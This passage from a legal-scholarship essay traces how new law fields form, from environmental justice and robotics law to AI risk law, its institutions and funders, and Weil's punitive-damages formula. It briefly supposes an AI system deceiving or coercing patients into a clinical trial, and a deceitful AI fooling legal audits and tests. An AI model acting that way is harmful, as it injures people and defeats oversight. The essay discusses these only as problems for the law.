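Ruhl and Salzman took the idea of an overlay from environmental justice. The pollution statutes of the 1970s were designed to reduce total pollution, with little regard for who was still exposed to it. In the early 1980s, a Black community in Warren County, North Carolina, fought the state's plan for a hazardous waste landfill there. Studies by the United Church of Christ and a congressional watchdog agency then found that such landfills tended to be near poor and minority communities. Reading the air, water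 or waste statutes separately could not have revealed this pattern, because it came from how officials applied them together.

Environmental justice grew quickly as a field. By 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a working group on the subject, and in 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to consider whether their actions unfairly burdened minority and low-income communities. Law reviews held symposia, and an early textbook appeared in 1995. But Congress never passed an environmental justice act, and Clinton's order gave nobody a right to sue. Ruhl and Salzman acknowledged that critics called the field window dressing. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA still lacked a proper framework for its environmental justice work.

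President Trump revoked Clinton's order in January 2025, and that March the agency announced it would close its environmental justice offices. New Jersey's version has a firmer basis in a 2020 state law, which generally requires regulators to refuse permits for certain new facilities, such as incinerators, if they would add disproportionately to the burdens on communities that already have more than their share. An overlay can therefore have real force, but one that depends on executive orders lasts only as long as presidents support it.

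### What has happened to adaptation law since 2013

The prediction that existing fields would handle most of the legal issues has held up fairly well. Insurance law is a good example because it assumed that the past was a reliable guide, which is the kind of assumption Ruhl and Salzman had in mind. California used to require insurers to base the catastrophe portion of homeowners' premiums on average losses over at least the previous 20 years. In December 2024, it began letting them use computer models of future wildfire losses. Regulators thus dropped the old assumption while staying within insurance law.

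Congress has passed no general adaptation law, but California has adopted something like the planning version of the overlay. A 2015 statute requires cities and counties to address climate risks in their general plans, and a 2023 statute requires local governments on the coast and San Francisco Bay to plan for sea-level rise by 2034. California already had a long tradition of local planning, so it might well have passed these laws without the influence of legal theorists.

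Climate change became a major subject within environmental law. *The Origins of Climate Awareness in the Legal Academy*, a 2021 Legal Planet post by the Berkeley law professor Dan Farber, calls it the field's central concern. Scholars were slow to take it up, and Farber thought one likely reason was that there were no legal developments to discuss. He found only a handful of references in law reviews before 1985, including a 1978 article on nuclear power by Stephen Breyer, the future Supreme Court justice.

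Climate adaptation law has a literature and some state statutes, but no separate doctrine. Journals, reference books and casebooks on climate law existed by 2012, but most covered emissions as well as adaptation.

### Health law and the Horse Manifesto

Health law has nearly every sign of recognition. It has casebooks, long-established programs such as Boston University's, and specialized journals, including the *American Journal of Law & Medicine*, which published Mariner's article on the field. Courts have also developed rules for its problems. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit held that doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider important when choosing treatment. Congress has passed major health statutes, from Medicare and Medicaid in 1965 to the Affordable Care Act in 2010, though health law scholars did not necessarily shape them.

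Mark Hall, a health law scholar, shares Elhauge's doubts about whether these parts belong together and has called the subject a "hodgepodge" of four separate branches. The duty in *Canterbury* is part of negligence law, while Medicare is a government benefit with its own regulations. Ruhl and Salzman suggest that health law may still rely too heavily on tort and contract, much as pollution law once relied on nuisance.

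Mariner's test of acceptance is enough to settle health law's status as a field in practice. Health law might also pass Aagaard's stricter test, because shared facts may hold it together, as Aagaard thinks they do environmental law. Patients often cannot judge the treatment they are buying, and an insurer or the government usually pays much of the bill. Both facts affect how the law applies in disputes over consent, malpractice and coverage.

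Farber thinks law schools should worry less about such tests. In his 2015 Legal Planet post, the "Horse Manifesto," he accepts the insult and suggests that law schools "embrace the Horse." He argues that traditional fields are organized by type of legal rule. Torts deals with civil liability that people did not consent to, contracts with civil liability that they did, and criminal law with punishment. A clever lawyer can work in these fields without knowing much about any industry or policy, which suits professors, student editors and appellate judges.

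But this way of dividing the law leaves out most modern regulation, including health care, energy, telecommunications and finance. Specialists in those subjects have to understand complicated facts and often write for legislators and agencies as well as courts. Farber warned that law schools neglecting these subjects would become irrelevant to much of legal practice and leave a large part of their teaching to practicing lawyers. One reader replied that this might be acceptable, since professors could teach general principles and students could learn the details on the job.

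Farber had a stake in the argument as an environmental law scholar and co-author of a casebook on disaster law, another young subject with similar problems. His case for teaching these subjects is still persuasive, and it does not require them to be unified.

### Robotics law

Robotics law began with a more deliberate argument for a separate field. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, identified three qualities that distinguish robots from the internet:

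- Embodiment: a robot's software can cause physical injury.
- Emergence: a robot can behave in ways that its makers and owners did not expect.
- Social valence: people react to robots as if they were alive. Soldiers have put themselves in danger to save military robots.

Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought a technology justified a separate legal field if it forced systematic changes in law or legal institutions to preserve the existing balance of values. Railroads arguably met this test by helping to make negligence the usual basis for liability, and radio by leading to a new federal agency. Dozens of states already had laws on robots, including drones and driverless cars, but Calo did not think new statutes were enough.

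Calo expected robots to meet it too. If a robot did something that would be a crime for a human, there could be a victim but nobody who had intended any harm. Calo suggested making it a minor offense to deploy a machine capable of causing a particular injury if that injury then happens. Negligence law has a similar problem, because liability usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the accident. Calo also proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to give other agencies technical help. The Department of Transportation had needed NASA engineers to investigate Toyota drivers' claims that faulty software caused sudden acceleration.

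This was a better answer to Easterbrook than Lessig's, because it identified one problem that affected several areas of law. A way to handle unpredictable machines in criminal law might also help courts in injury cases. Calo wanted robotics law to develop separately from cyberlaw but to borrow from it, especially its attention to how software controls people and its practice of working with engineers.

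In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) praised the article but rejected the idea that a technology has essential qualities, because people keep finding new uses for their tools. He noted that someone thirty years earlier might have said the essential feature of a cell phone was making calls away from home. He argued that even the risk of physical injury stood out to lawyers partly because courts had limited lawsuits over purely economic losses from software and Congress had protected online services from many other claims.

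Balkin also saw no reason to separate robots sharply from other AI systems, because AI systems without bodies could also cause serious harm, for instance by destabilizing financial markets. He thought the main problem was how to divide rights and duties among people when a machine did something useful or harmful. Dozens of programmers might have worked on the machine's software, and its owner would probably claim credit for its inventions but deny responsibility for its accidents.

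He called another problem the substitution effect. People let machines stand in for humans or animals for some purposes, but treat them as objects for others. A government might send robots into battle because robots have no families and it would lose less public support if they were destroyed.

Balkin was right to distrust the boundary around robots. The AI systems that have attracted the most legal attention, such as chatbots, have no bodies. The history of We Robot, the field's main conference, also supports his view. Michael Froomkin, a professor at the University of Miami School of Law, founded the conference in 2012, according to the school's *We Robot*. *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), by the journalist Wendy Grossman on net.wars, names Calo and Ian Kerr as co-founders. The first conference was about what difference robots made. Grossman writes that by 2019 AI software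 seemed the more immediate danger. The next meeting, in Oxford in April 2027, will cover "robots and other emergent digital technologies," according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*.

Robotics law has lasting institutions. We Robot has met almost every year and has attracted many engineers. For practicing lawyers, AcademicJobs' *2026 Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute* lists the American Bar Association's eighth annual meeting, though the meeting's title names AI before robotics. But Congress has not created Calo's commission. State laws on drones and driverless cars deal with particular machines, and courts have not adopted a general doctrine for robots.

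Calo (2025) now argues for a wider field. *Law and Technology* proposes a step-by-step method for analyzing any technology and says that law and technology deserves to be a field but "has yet to cohere." Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, agrees that the subject had long lacked a systematic, teachable method.

### Technology law

BJ Ard and Rebecca Crootof had already proposed one. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, organized the subject around the kinds of legal uncertainty that technologies create. They later wrote a free coursebook, which University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026) announced that September. An October 2025 draft of its first chapter, Crootof and Ard's *Technology Law* (2025), describes three kinds of uncertainty:

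- Application: does an existing rule cover this situation, and how?
- Normative: what should the law be trying to achieve?
- Institutional: which court, agency or legislature should decide?

Separating these questions can keep people from answering different ones without realizing it. One lawyer may ask whether the law classifies gig workers as employees, while another asks whether that classification is fair. After identifying the uncertainty, lawmakers choose how cautious to be. If they wait, people harmed by the technology have to campaign for a new law, whereas if they regulate early, those who benefit from it have to campaign for looser rules. Lawmakers then decide whether to extend an existing rule, write a new one, or reconsider the whole system of regulation.

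Crootof applied this method to cars that could drive themselves back to the lender after a missed payment. Existing repossession law aims to protect public safety, and a judge could ask how that aim applies to a driverless car. But borrowers would also lose protections that nobody had needed to write down, such as the chance to deal with a person. Crootof concluded that legislators should protect these interests in advance, because courts deciding individual injury cases would probably not consider all of them.

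Ard and Crootof present technology law as a middle way between Easterbrook and Lessig. They agree with Easterbrook that lawyers do not need a new field for every invention, and with Lessig that studying one technology can teach lessons about the rest of the law. Unlike Calo in 2015, they do not ask whether a technology is exceptional. They include easy cases, such as whether speed limits apply to the latest Honda Civic, which show how the law usually handles change. Their framework avoids Balkin's objection because it does not depend on any machine having fixed qualities.

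But the framework is so broad that it may not describe a distinct field. Changing ideas about marriage raised all three kinds of uncertainty in family law without any new machine. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, connects the 2021 article to H.L.A. Hart's puzzle about what counts as a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from a park, which is a general problem of legal interpretation. The reviewer thinks repeated use of the framework may eventually produce an integrated body of thought about law and technology.

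The coursebook compares technology law with health law and environmental law, which also cross older subjects. Technology law is closer to environmental justice, because it supplies questions to ask in many fields and leaves the rules to those fields. It has a growing literature and a course that any school can adopt. Its framework can help a judge see what is at stake in a dispute over a self-driving car, but the judge must still decide the case under tort, contract or property law.

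## Who is building AI risk law, and with what resources

Calo, Crootof and Ard organized their proposed fields around technologies, while the lawyers behind AI risk law started from a kind of harm. They asked how the law could keep advanced AI from killing people or taking away their freedom on a large scale. Two groups have done much of the organizing. One is a think tank that began among friends at Harvard Law School in 2019, and the other is a network of law professors formed in 2023.

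### Two subjects with similar names

Since the 1980s, computer scientists and lawyers have used the phrase "AI and law" for computer models of legal reasoning, a different subject from AI risk law, which treats AI as something the law has to control. These researchers write programs for legal work that apply statutes or produce arguments from precedent. One early program, HYPO, compared a trade secrets dispute with past cases and produced arguments for each side. The researchers held their first international conference in 1987 and have had a journal, *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, since 1992.

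AI risk law is also narrower than the general study of how to regulate AI. Sag's *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* describes an annual meeting that he and Charlotte Tschider founded in 2022 and Emory University's law school now hosts. Its prizes for best paper have gone to work on human oversight of automated decisions, the safety of driving software, and the division of power between states and the federal government. Large-scale harm is only one possible topic. But the two groups of scholars overlap. Past participants include Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib, Kevin Frazier and Chinmayi Sharma, who later called for a field of AI safety law, along with Ard, Crootof and Froomkin from the debates over robots and technology.

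### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

In a 2004 book, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner complained that lawyers knew too little science to help prevent catastrophes, and urged law schools to train some who knew enough. In *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) sees the founders of the Legal Priorities Project as the lawyers Posner had hoped for, although few of them had scientific training.

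According to its own *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) began as a project to find out which legal research would do the most good. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. AI was one candidate, and the project also studied pandemic preparedness and institutional design. Its researchers surveyed legal scholars around the world about protecting future generations, and found references to future generations in 81 national constitutions. The members eventually concluded that AI was the most important legal challenge of their time, dropped their other subjects, and renamed the organization LawAI.

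LawAI, a private institute for legal research, spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71 percent of it on staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its core staff grew from 20 to 28, and the institute expected it to grow by another half in 2026. Winter estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the U.S. government's main office for testing advanced AI models, has a budget of roughly $10 million, about twice what LawAI spent.

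LawAI has three research teams. One works on American law, one on European Union law, and one on legal ideas for AI systems that do not exist yet. Much of their work is advising governments. In 2025 Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code. That summer the American team briefed congressional staff on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and argued that it might violate the Byrd Rule, which keeps unrelated matters out of budget bills. The Senate removed the proposal, though there were many other reasons for doing so. These are the institute's own descriptions of its work, and they show that officials wanted its advice but not how much difference the advice made.

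### How these lawyers choose their problems

Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied this community for three years. Over five months in 2021 and 2022, Bliss observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project and read its internal documents. Bliss also attended more than 20 conferences and workshops and interviewed 53 people, including the project's staff, affiliates and summer fellows, and advocates at other organizations concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanently ruined future).

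Most public-interest lawyers start with a cause they care about or a community that needs help. These lawyers left the cause open. They borrowed their method from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. As Bliss describes it, the method works like this:

1. Rank possible causes by importance (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), neglect (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much further work could help).
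2. Work backward from the chosen goal. One internal chart began with protecting humanity's long-term potential, which its authors admitted was "far too vague" to guide decisions, and worked back to steps such as getting to know organizations that dealt with policymakers.
3. Before doing anything, ask what would happen otherwise. The project debated at length whether to comment on a planned United Nations declaration on future generations, because the same hours might achieve more elsewhere.

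The ranking explains why the project changed subjects. Early in the study, it concentrated on engineered pandemics, partly because lawsuits over unsafe laboratories looked feasible. Members already considered AI important and neglected, but they did not see what lawyers could do about it. They moved to AI as legal and political opportunities appeared, and in principle they could move again if the ranking changed. The lawyers at Airlie House, by contrast, had come to stop pollution and probably would not have voted to work on something else.

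Before effective altruists accepted law as a way to do good, they told law students to take well-paid jobs and give the money away. They thought, as one participant put it, that "litigation is useless, law is useless." The project's members never fully lost this skepticism. For example, they discussed creating legal rights for future generations but kept reminding each other that courts might not enforce them.

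They also worried about accountability, because people who do not exist yet cannot say what they want, complain, or fire their lawyer, as the residents of a polluted town can. Some members disciplined themselves by remembering that the $5,000 they spent on an event could instead have saved a child from a preventable disease.

Bliss's findings call for some caution because Bliss was close to the group. In the article, Bliss reports agreeing with the community's basic concern, moving from observing its strategy discussions to joining them, and inviting participants to comment on a draft. According to Bliss's curriculum vitae, Bliss has also been an affiliate of the institute since 2021 and was a senior research fellow of the Legal Priorities Project in 2022–23. The description of how the group ranked causes is still credible, since it rests on meetings and documents as well as interviews. It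 is easier to doubt Bliss's praise of the group as more willing than academics to question its own assumptions, because a friendly observer might make that judgment too readily.

The formal observation also ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It therefore covers a small project that was still choosing among causes, before it became a larger institute and settled on one. It also provides little information about the law professors who organized separately in 2023.

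### The professors' call for a field

In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In March 2024 eight legal scholars published the resulting ideas on the website Lawfare in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). They made "the case for AI safety law as a valuable field of scholarship" and invited others to join.

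Arbel and colleagues mainly argued that lawyers already knew a version of the central technical problem, which is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. Lawyers have long dealt with company directors, trustees and others who act on someone else's behalf but may serve themselves instead. Arbel and colleagues added that lawyers are used to writing rules for situations nobody can fully predict. They attached a list of research questions, sorted by existing legal fields from international law to tax, and acknowledged that it reflected the views of a small group at a single meeting.

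They defined the field's scope more carefully than the Airlie House participants had. They used "safety concerns" to mean the potential of advanced AI to cause "large-scale harm to human life, limb, and freedom." That definition is still broad, covering bioterrorism, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and AI systems acting against their designers' intentions, but it gives an editor or a teacher some basis for deciding what to leave out.

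The article also announced the Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars could discuss drafts and exchange ideas. The Center for AI Safety was interested in supplying technical help, including computing power. This is an unusual resource for a legal movement, but useful for testing how an AI system responds to a rule.

Universities have provided some institutional support. University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* describes an AI safety initiative led by Arbel and lists one of Arbel's articles in an "AI Safety Legal Paper Series." In April 2025 Bliss spoke at a Roundtable on AI Safety Law in Tuscaloosa, the university's home city. That September Arbel and Salib gave students at Harvard, their old law school, a lunchtime introduction to the subject. Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025) advertised an hour on catastrophic risk and possible regulation, with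 time for questions about careers and no technical background required.

### A symposium to win prestige

The professors also tried to get their subject into a leading law review. Where an article appears can affect whether its author gets hired or promoted. When a journal devotes a symposium to a subject, other scholars take it as a sign that the subject is worth their time.

A proposal on Manifund, a website that connects donors with projects, named Arbel, Salib and Frazier as the scholars who would approach the editors of several top law reviews and offer to pay for a symposium on AI safety. Having the money in hand was supposed to make editors more likely to agree. The chosen journal would issue a call for papers and bring the selected authors together in person, with the grant covering their flights and hotels. The proposal predicted that success would lend the subject "a lot of credibility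 and prestige" among legal academics and make later field-building easier. If no top journal was interested, the group could spend the grant on something else, such as a prize competition.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, supported the proposal on Manifund, where some people recommend grants from a shared pool of other donors' money. He argued that interest in AI among legal academics was surging and that this was the best time to ask. Manifund turned the project down because an unexpected rush of grants at the end of the year had used up the pool. It did not criticize the idea, and it encouraged the group to look for money elsewhere.

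The refusal is therefore not evidence of what law reviews thought of AI safety. Authors in this area have also placed articles in good journals without a symposium. The *Fordham Law Review* published an article by O'Keefe, Winter and two co-authors on making AI agents obey the law, and the *Wisconsin Law Review* accepted one by researchers affiliated with LawAI on which parts of an AI system developers should make public. Individual articles build their authors' reputations, but a symposium does more to persuade readers that the articles belong together.

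### Fellowships, retreats and a commentary

LawAI puts much of its field-building effort into training people. Its summer fellowship pays graduate law students, professionals and academics to do supervised research, and in 2025 it added a winter program. LawAI reports that fellowship applications rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. The summer fellowship alone drew 4,971, nearly eight times the 2024 total, so the 2025 figure appears to include about 1,100 applications for the winter program. The increase suggests strong demand for paid routes into AI policy, but it doesn't show how many applicants wanted to work on catastrophic risk in particular.

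The institute also held three main events in 2025, with more than 200 participants in all. One was a four-day forum in Cambridge, England, on the EU's AI laws. The other two ran again in 2026. LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* and *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* give the expected size and terms of the 2026 events.

| Program | Latest figures | Open to | What LawAI pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
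| Summer Research Fellowship | 4,971 applications in 2025 | Graduate law students, professionals, academics | Pay for fellows |
| Summer Institute on Law and AI, Virginia | About 90 people for four days, July 2026 | U.S. lawyers, law students, academics | Flights, rooms and meals |
| Workshop on Law-Following AI, Cambridge | About 100 people for two days, June 2026 | Scholars in law, AI and related fields | Meals, and travel for some people whose institutions cannot pay |

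LawAI's 2025 Summer Institute met at Airlie, Virginia, where environmental lawyers had gathered in 1969, and the 2026 institute met in nearby Warrenton. The 1969 conference drew people already active in environmental law, while the institute is more of an introduction to AI risk law. Speakers in 2025 included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a former National Security Council official, and topics ranged from liability insurance to export controls. In 2026, participants could also give short talks on their own work.

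The workshop has a narrower subject, the design of AI agents that refuse to break the law. One question on its program was how such an agent should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal. Researchers in the older field of "AI and law" have worked on a similar problem since HYPO, so the two groups may have more to learn from each other than their separate histories suggest.

Two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and three more people from LawAI's programs had accepted jobs there for 2026. The office enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, so even five people could matter there. Other former fellows and scholars have gone to AI companies, universities and think tanks.

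The field's most substantial reference work is also European. LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced an online guide to the parts of the AI Act that govern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. LawAI produces the guide with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. It began in April 2026 with the act's fifth chapter, and the editors are adding others as they finish them. For each provision, the commentary explains where the wording is clear or ambiguous and gives the best arguments for each reading. Contributors must say so if they prefer one reading. The commentary's role resembles that of the *Environmental Law Reporter* in its early years.

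By late 2026, AI risk law thus had many standing organizations, one of the five signs of recognition. It was less established in the law school curriculum. Fellowships, retreats and a lunchtime talk can recruit people, but none is a regular course for credit. The Cambridge guide is a reference book for people who already work with the act, and does not serve as a casebook. A paper series and scattered law review articles do not replace a journal devoted to the field.

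### Economics lessons for federal judges

The best evidence that paid training, such as a fellowship, can change the law as well as lawyers' careers comes from law and economics, the movement that uses economic analysis to study legal rules. In 1976 Henry Manne, one of its organizers, started a two-week economics course for federal judges. Companies and pro-business foundations provided much of the funding. Judges stayed at a beachside hotel with all expenses paid, and they could bring their families. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

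Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, examined whether the course affected how those judges ruled. They could not simply compare judges who went with judges who stayed away, because people who already liked economics might have been more likely to sign up. But the course usually had more applicants than places and admitted them in the order they applied, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on luck. Ash and colleagues used this in three steps:

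1. They took only judges who attended at some point, and measured how each one's decisions changed afterward.
2. They compared that change with what happened over the same period among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.
3. They relied on the courts' practice of assigning cases at random, which meant that the judges they compared were hearing similar cases.

The data covered about 200,000 appeals and a million criminal sentences. After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted more often against agencies that regulate labor and the environment. Trial judges became more likely to send defendants to prison, although criminal law was not a focus of the teaching. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated that after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom over sentences in *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges who had taken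 the course imposed sentences about 20 percent, or ten months, longer. That estimate is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a draft and the later study mainly measured whether a judge imposed prison at all.

The method can detect only short-term effects, because the comparison judges either had already taken the course or would take it later. It also cannot show how the course would have affected judges who never chose to go. When Ash and colleagues added those judges to the comparison, the results for agencies and sentencing held up, but the increase in economic language was no longer statistically significant. They also could not completely rule out that some judges applied just as their views were changing. Still, it is striking that two weeks of lectures made any measurable difference to the votes of judges with life tenure and strong professional habits. These judges ruled more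 often against agencies including the Environmental Protection Agency, so the course affected environmental law without any change in the statutes.

AI risk lawyers can take only limited encouragement from this. Manne taught sitting judges, and his subject was an established discipline with textbooks and decades of research. LawAI mostly teaches students and scholars, and much of its material concerns disasters that have not happened. Its work with officials is closer to what Manne did. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017) in which utility regulators set prices more in line with standard finance theory after taking a course on it. This suggests that training can influence regulators too, at least when it teaches a method they can apply to their next decision.

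### Whether donors set the agenda

Manne's course also shows how donors can influence the law without telling anyone how to decide a case. Manne asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing the course's relevance to antitrust law, and all of them paid. He admitted judges in order of application, partly to avoid the charge that he was recruiting those whom contributors had targeted. He also invited economists of different political views, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the liberal economists were confined to topics unlikely to cause trouble, such as supply and demand.

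Critics have raised a similar concern about AI safety research, which depends heavily on donors connected with effective altruism. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarizes their complaint that the field's ties to that movement, and to longtermism (the view that today's decisions should give great weight to the distant future), have made it ideologically uniform and shut out other people. Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's online forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found a close-knit network that relied on trust and reputation, had outsized influence on policy, and risked becoming a monoculture.

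Bliss estimated that donors had committed more than $10 billion to effective altruist causes, which include reducing existential risk, even after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged much of a fortune once valued at $29 billion to reducing existential risk, and was later convicted of fraud. His fraud does not make the risk any smaller, but some journalists and academics then dismissed the whole concern as a billionaire's fantasy or a public relations exercise. The collapse showed how much a young field can suffer when it depends on a few very rich people.

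For law, the more serious objection is that funding may influence what scholars choose to study. If donors who fear an AI catastrophe pay for fellowships, travel and salaries, young lawyers will write about catastrophe rather than, say, hiring software that discriminates. Each article may be honest, yet legislators who consult this literature could get a distorted idea of which problems matter most. One of Bliss's interviewees described an eleven-week program for about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some of them thought at first that concern for the distant future was "almost ridiculous" in a country with so much hunger and corruption. By the end, they rated people in the far future as most deserving of concern. The organizer was pleased, but a critic could say that the students had learned their sponsors' priorities.

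Defenders point out that the Legal Priorities Project welcomed disagreement and changed its priorities, which would have been unlikely if it had been committed to one cause from the start. But its members mostly argued with people who accepted the same method of ranking causes, and Bliss found that white men from wealthy countries were overrepresented in the wider community. Bliss recommended recruiting more widely but warned that a larger movement might lose its habits of doubt and debate.

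A second answer is that the field has changed. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that AI safety has broadened in response to its critics and now includes work on governance and on how whole systems fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to find flaws in their work, so that outsiders can check it. The Cambridge Commentary's policy of setting out both sides of a disputed provision serves a similar purpose. These measures help readers judge existing research but do less about the research that was never done because nobody funded it.

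LawAI responds that it is nonpartisan and has many kinds of donors, including foundations, large individual donors and some small ones. This variety offers some protection, provided the donors do not all share the same outlook. The early environmental litigation groups relied heavily on the Ford Foundation, whereas Berkeley's technology law center had support from many law firms. AI risk law could get support like Berkeley's if law firms and insurers came to need people trained in it. AI companies have more money than either, but they would also have the most to gain from influencing the training.

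## Whether AI risk law has rules of its own

When Arbel and colleagues called for a field of AI safety law in March 2024, they listed 64 research questions. Ten were general background, and they sorted the other 54 under 11 headings. Every heading except political economy names an existing area of law. The antitrust questions include whether AI companies may lawfully agree to pause development, and the tax questions include how to tax those companies to keep development at a desirable pace. One constitutional question is whether the government would owe compensation for shutting down a dangerous model in an emergency, as it does when it takes someone's land for a road.

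### Sixty-four questions and the horse objection

This example strongly supports Easterbrook's argument. An antitrust lawyer would assess a pause under the rules on agreements between competitors, which would also apply to carmakers who agreed to delay a new engine. Those rules would not help with the tax question. Some scholars conclude that lawmakers should adapt existing rules. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that regulators were applying the rules on employment, credit, housing and public benefits to predictive software years before ChatGPT. People who regard generative AI as a "normal technology" want to strengthen those rules and the agencies that enforce them.

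Arbel and colleagues wanted lawyers of every kind to contribute, including those who feared that the subject required mathematics or engineering, so they could answer that the headings were mainly meant to recruit people. That explains the headings but does not make the subject coherent.

The ten background questions offer a better answer, because most belong to no existing field. They include whether to regulate the engineer, the company or the system, and how to audit a system that may be inscrutable and even deceitful. Deceit could matter in many kinds of case. An official checking whether companies had kept a promise to pause, a judge deciding whether a developer had been careless, and a tax inspector rewarding safe design might all rely on tests that the system could fool. Aagaard's test requires shared features that affect how the law applies and are distinctive as a set, and the possibility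 of deceit might be one such feature.

Aagaard also makes allowances that help a young subject. A field may hold together through overlapping similarities among its cases, without one feature that they all share. It may also consist of a method, as law and economics does, and have no body of law of its own. But Aagaard measures a field's strength by how much its shared features explain what happens in it, compared with the other features of each case. The 2024 list does poorly on that measure, since the legality of a pause would depend mostly on ordinary antitrust law. Arbel and colleagues also weakened their case by calling AI alignment another version of a problem lawyers already knew. If they are right, the law of agents and company directors may already contain many of the answers.

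### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million or ten million.

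Weil's solution relies on punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Courts would award them when an AI system caused a smaller harm that pointed to a larger danger. In Weil's example, a system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces patients into joining, and some of them fall ill. When those patients sued, the court would also make the developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked.

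Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, measured when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm expected from the system. Dividing one by the other gives the plaintiff's share.
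- EP shows how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all the injuries.

Suppose, as Weil does, that the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the deaths of about 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. N is a millionth of that, or $80 billion. If the patients' losses total $100 million and one patient lost $1 million, that patient's share is 1 percent. The patient's punitive award is $800 million if the loss has an average connection to the extinction risk, and $400 million if it has half the average connection. All the patients' punitive awards total $80 billion.

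The formula gives developers a reason to reduce the larger danger. A developer that halved the harm to patients without making extinction less likely would still owe $80 billion in punitive damages. If it halved the chance of extinction, it would owe $40 billion.

To estimate N, experts would list ways in which the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would multiply the chance that the system was capable of it by the chance that a capable system would do it. If both chances were one in a thousand, the result would be one in a million. Adding the results would give a lower bound, since the experts would probably miss some possibilities. Juries would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

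These estimates would be very uncertain, and a tenfold disagreement between experts would change the award tenfold. The definition of CT matters just as much. Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If the clinical trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the expected harm to patients was $10 million, not $100 million, and the punitive awards should total $800 billion. That would bankrupt nearly any company, which was the original problem. Weil suggests that courts could instead use the harm the system actually did. That would keep the total at $80 billion, but the developer would pay it only one time in ten, so its expected cost would be a tenth of what Weil intends.

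The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The award in this example is 800 times the compensation.

Weil acknowledges further limits in a post for LawAI. A company that pulls ahead may cause its rivals to hurry and take less care, but a court could not sensibly make that company pay for what they do. Some catastrophes might also come without any near miss, so courts would have no smaller case in which to award the damages. Nevertheless, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil thinks liability deals most directly with the basic problem that developers create risks for other people.

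Under Aagaard's test, the cases Weil has in mind share a legally relevant fact, the possibility of harm too large to compensate. But that fact is not distinctive to AI, because nuclear plants and laboratories that study dangerous viruses could also cause such harm. Congress passed a special liability law for nuclear accidents in 1957. Weil's proposed change to tort law could be valuable whether or not AI risk law is a field.

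### Regulating the system or its uses

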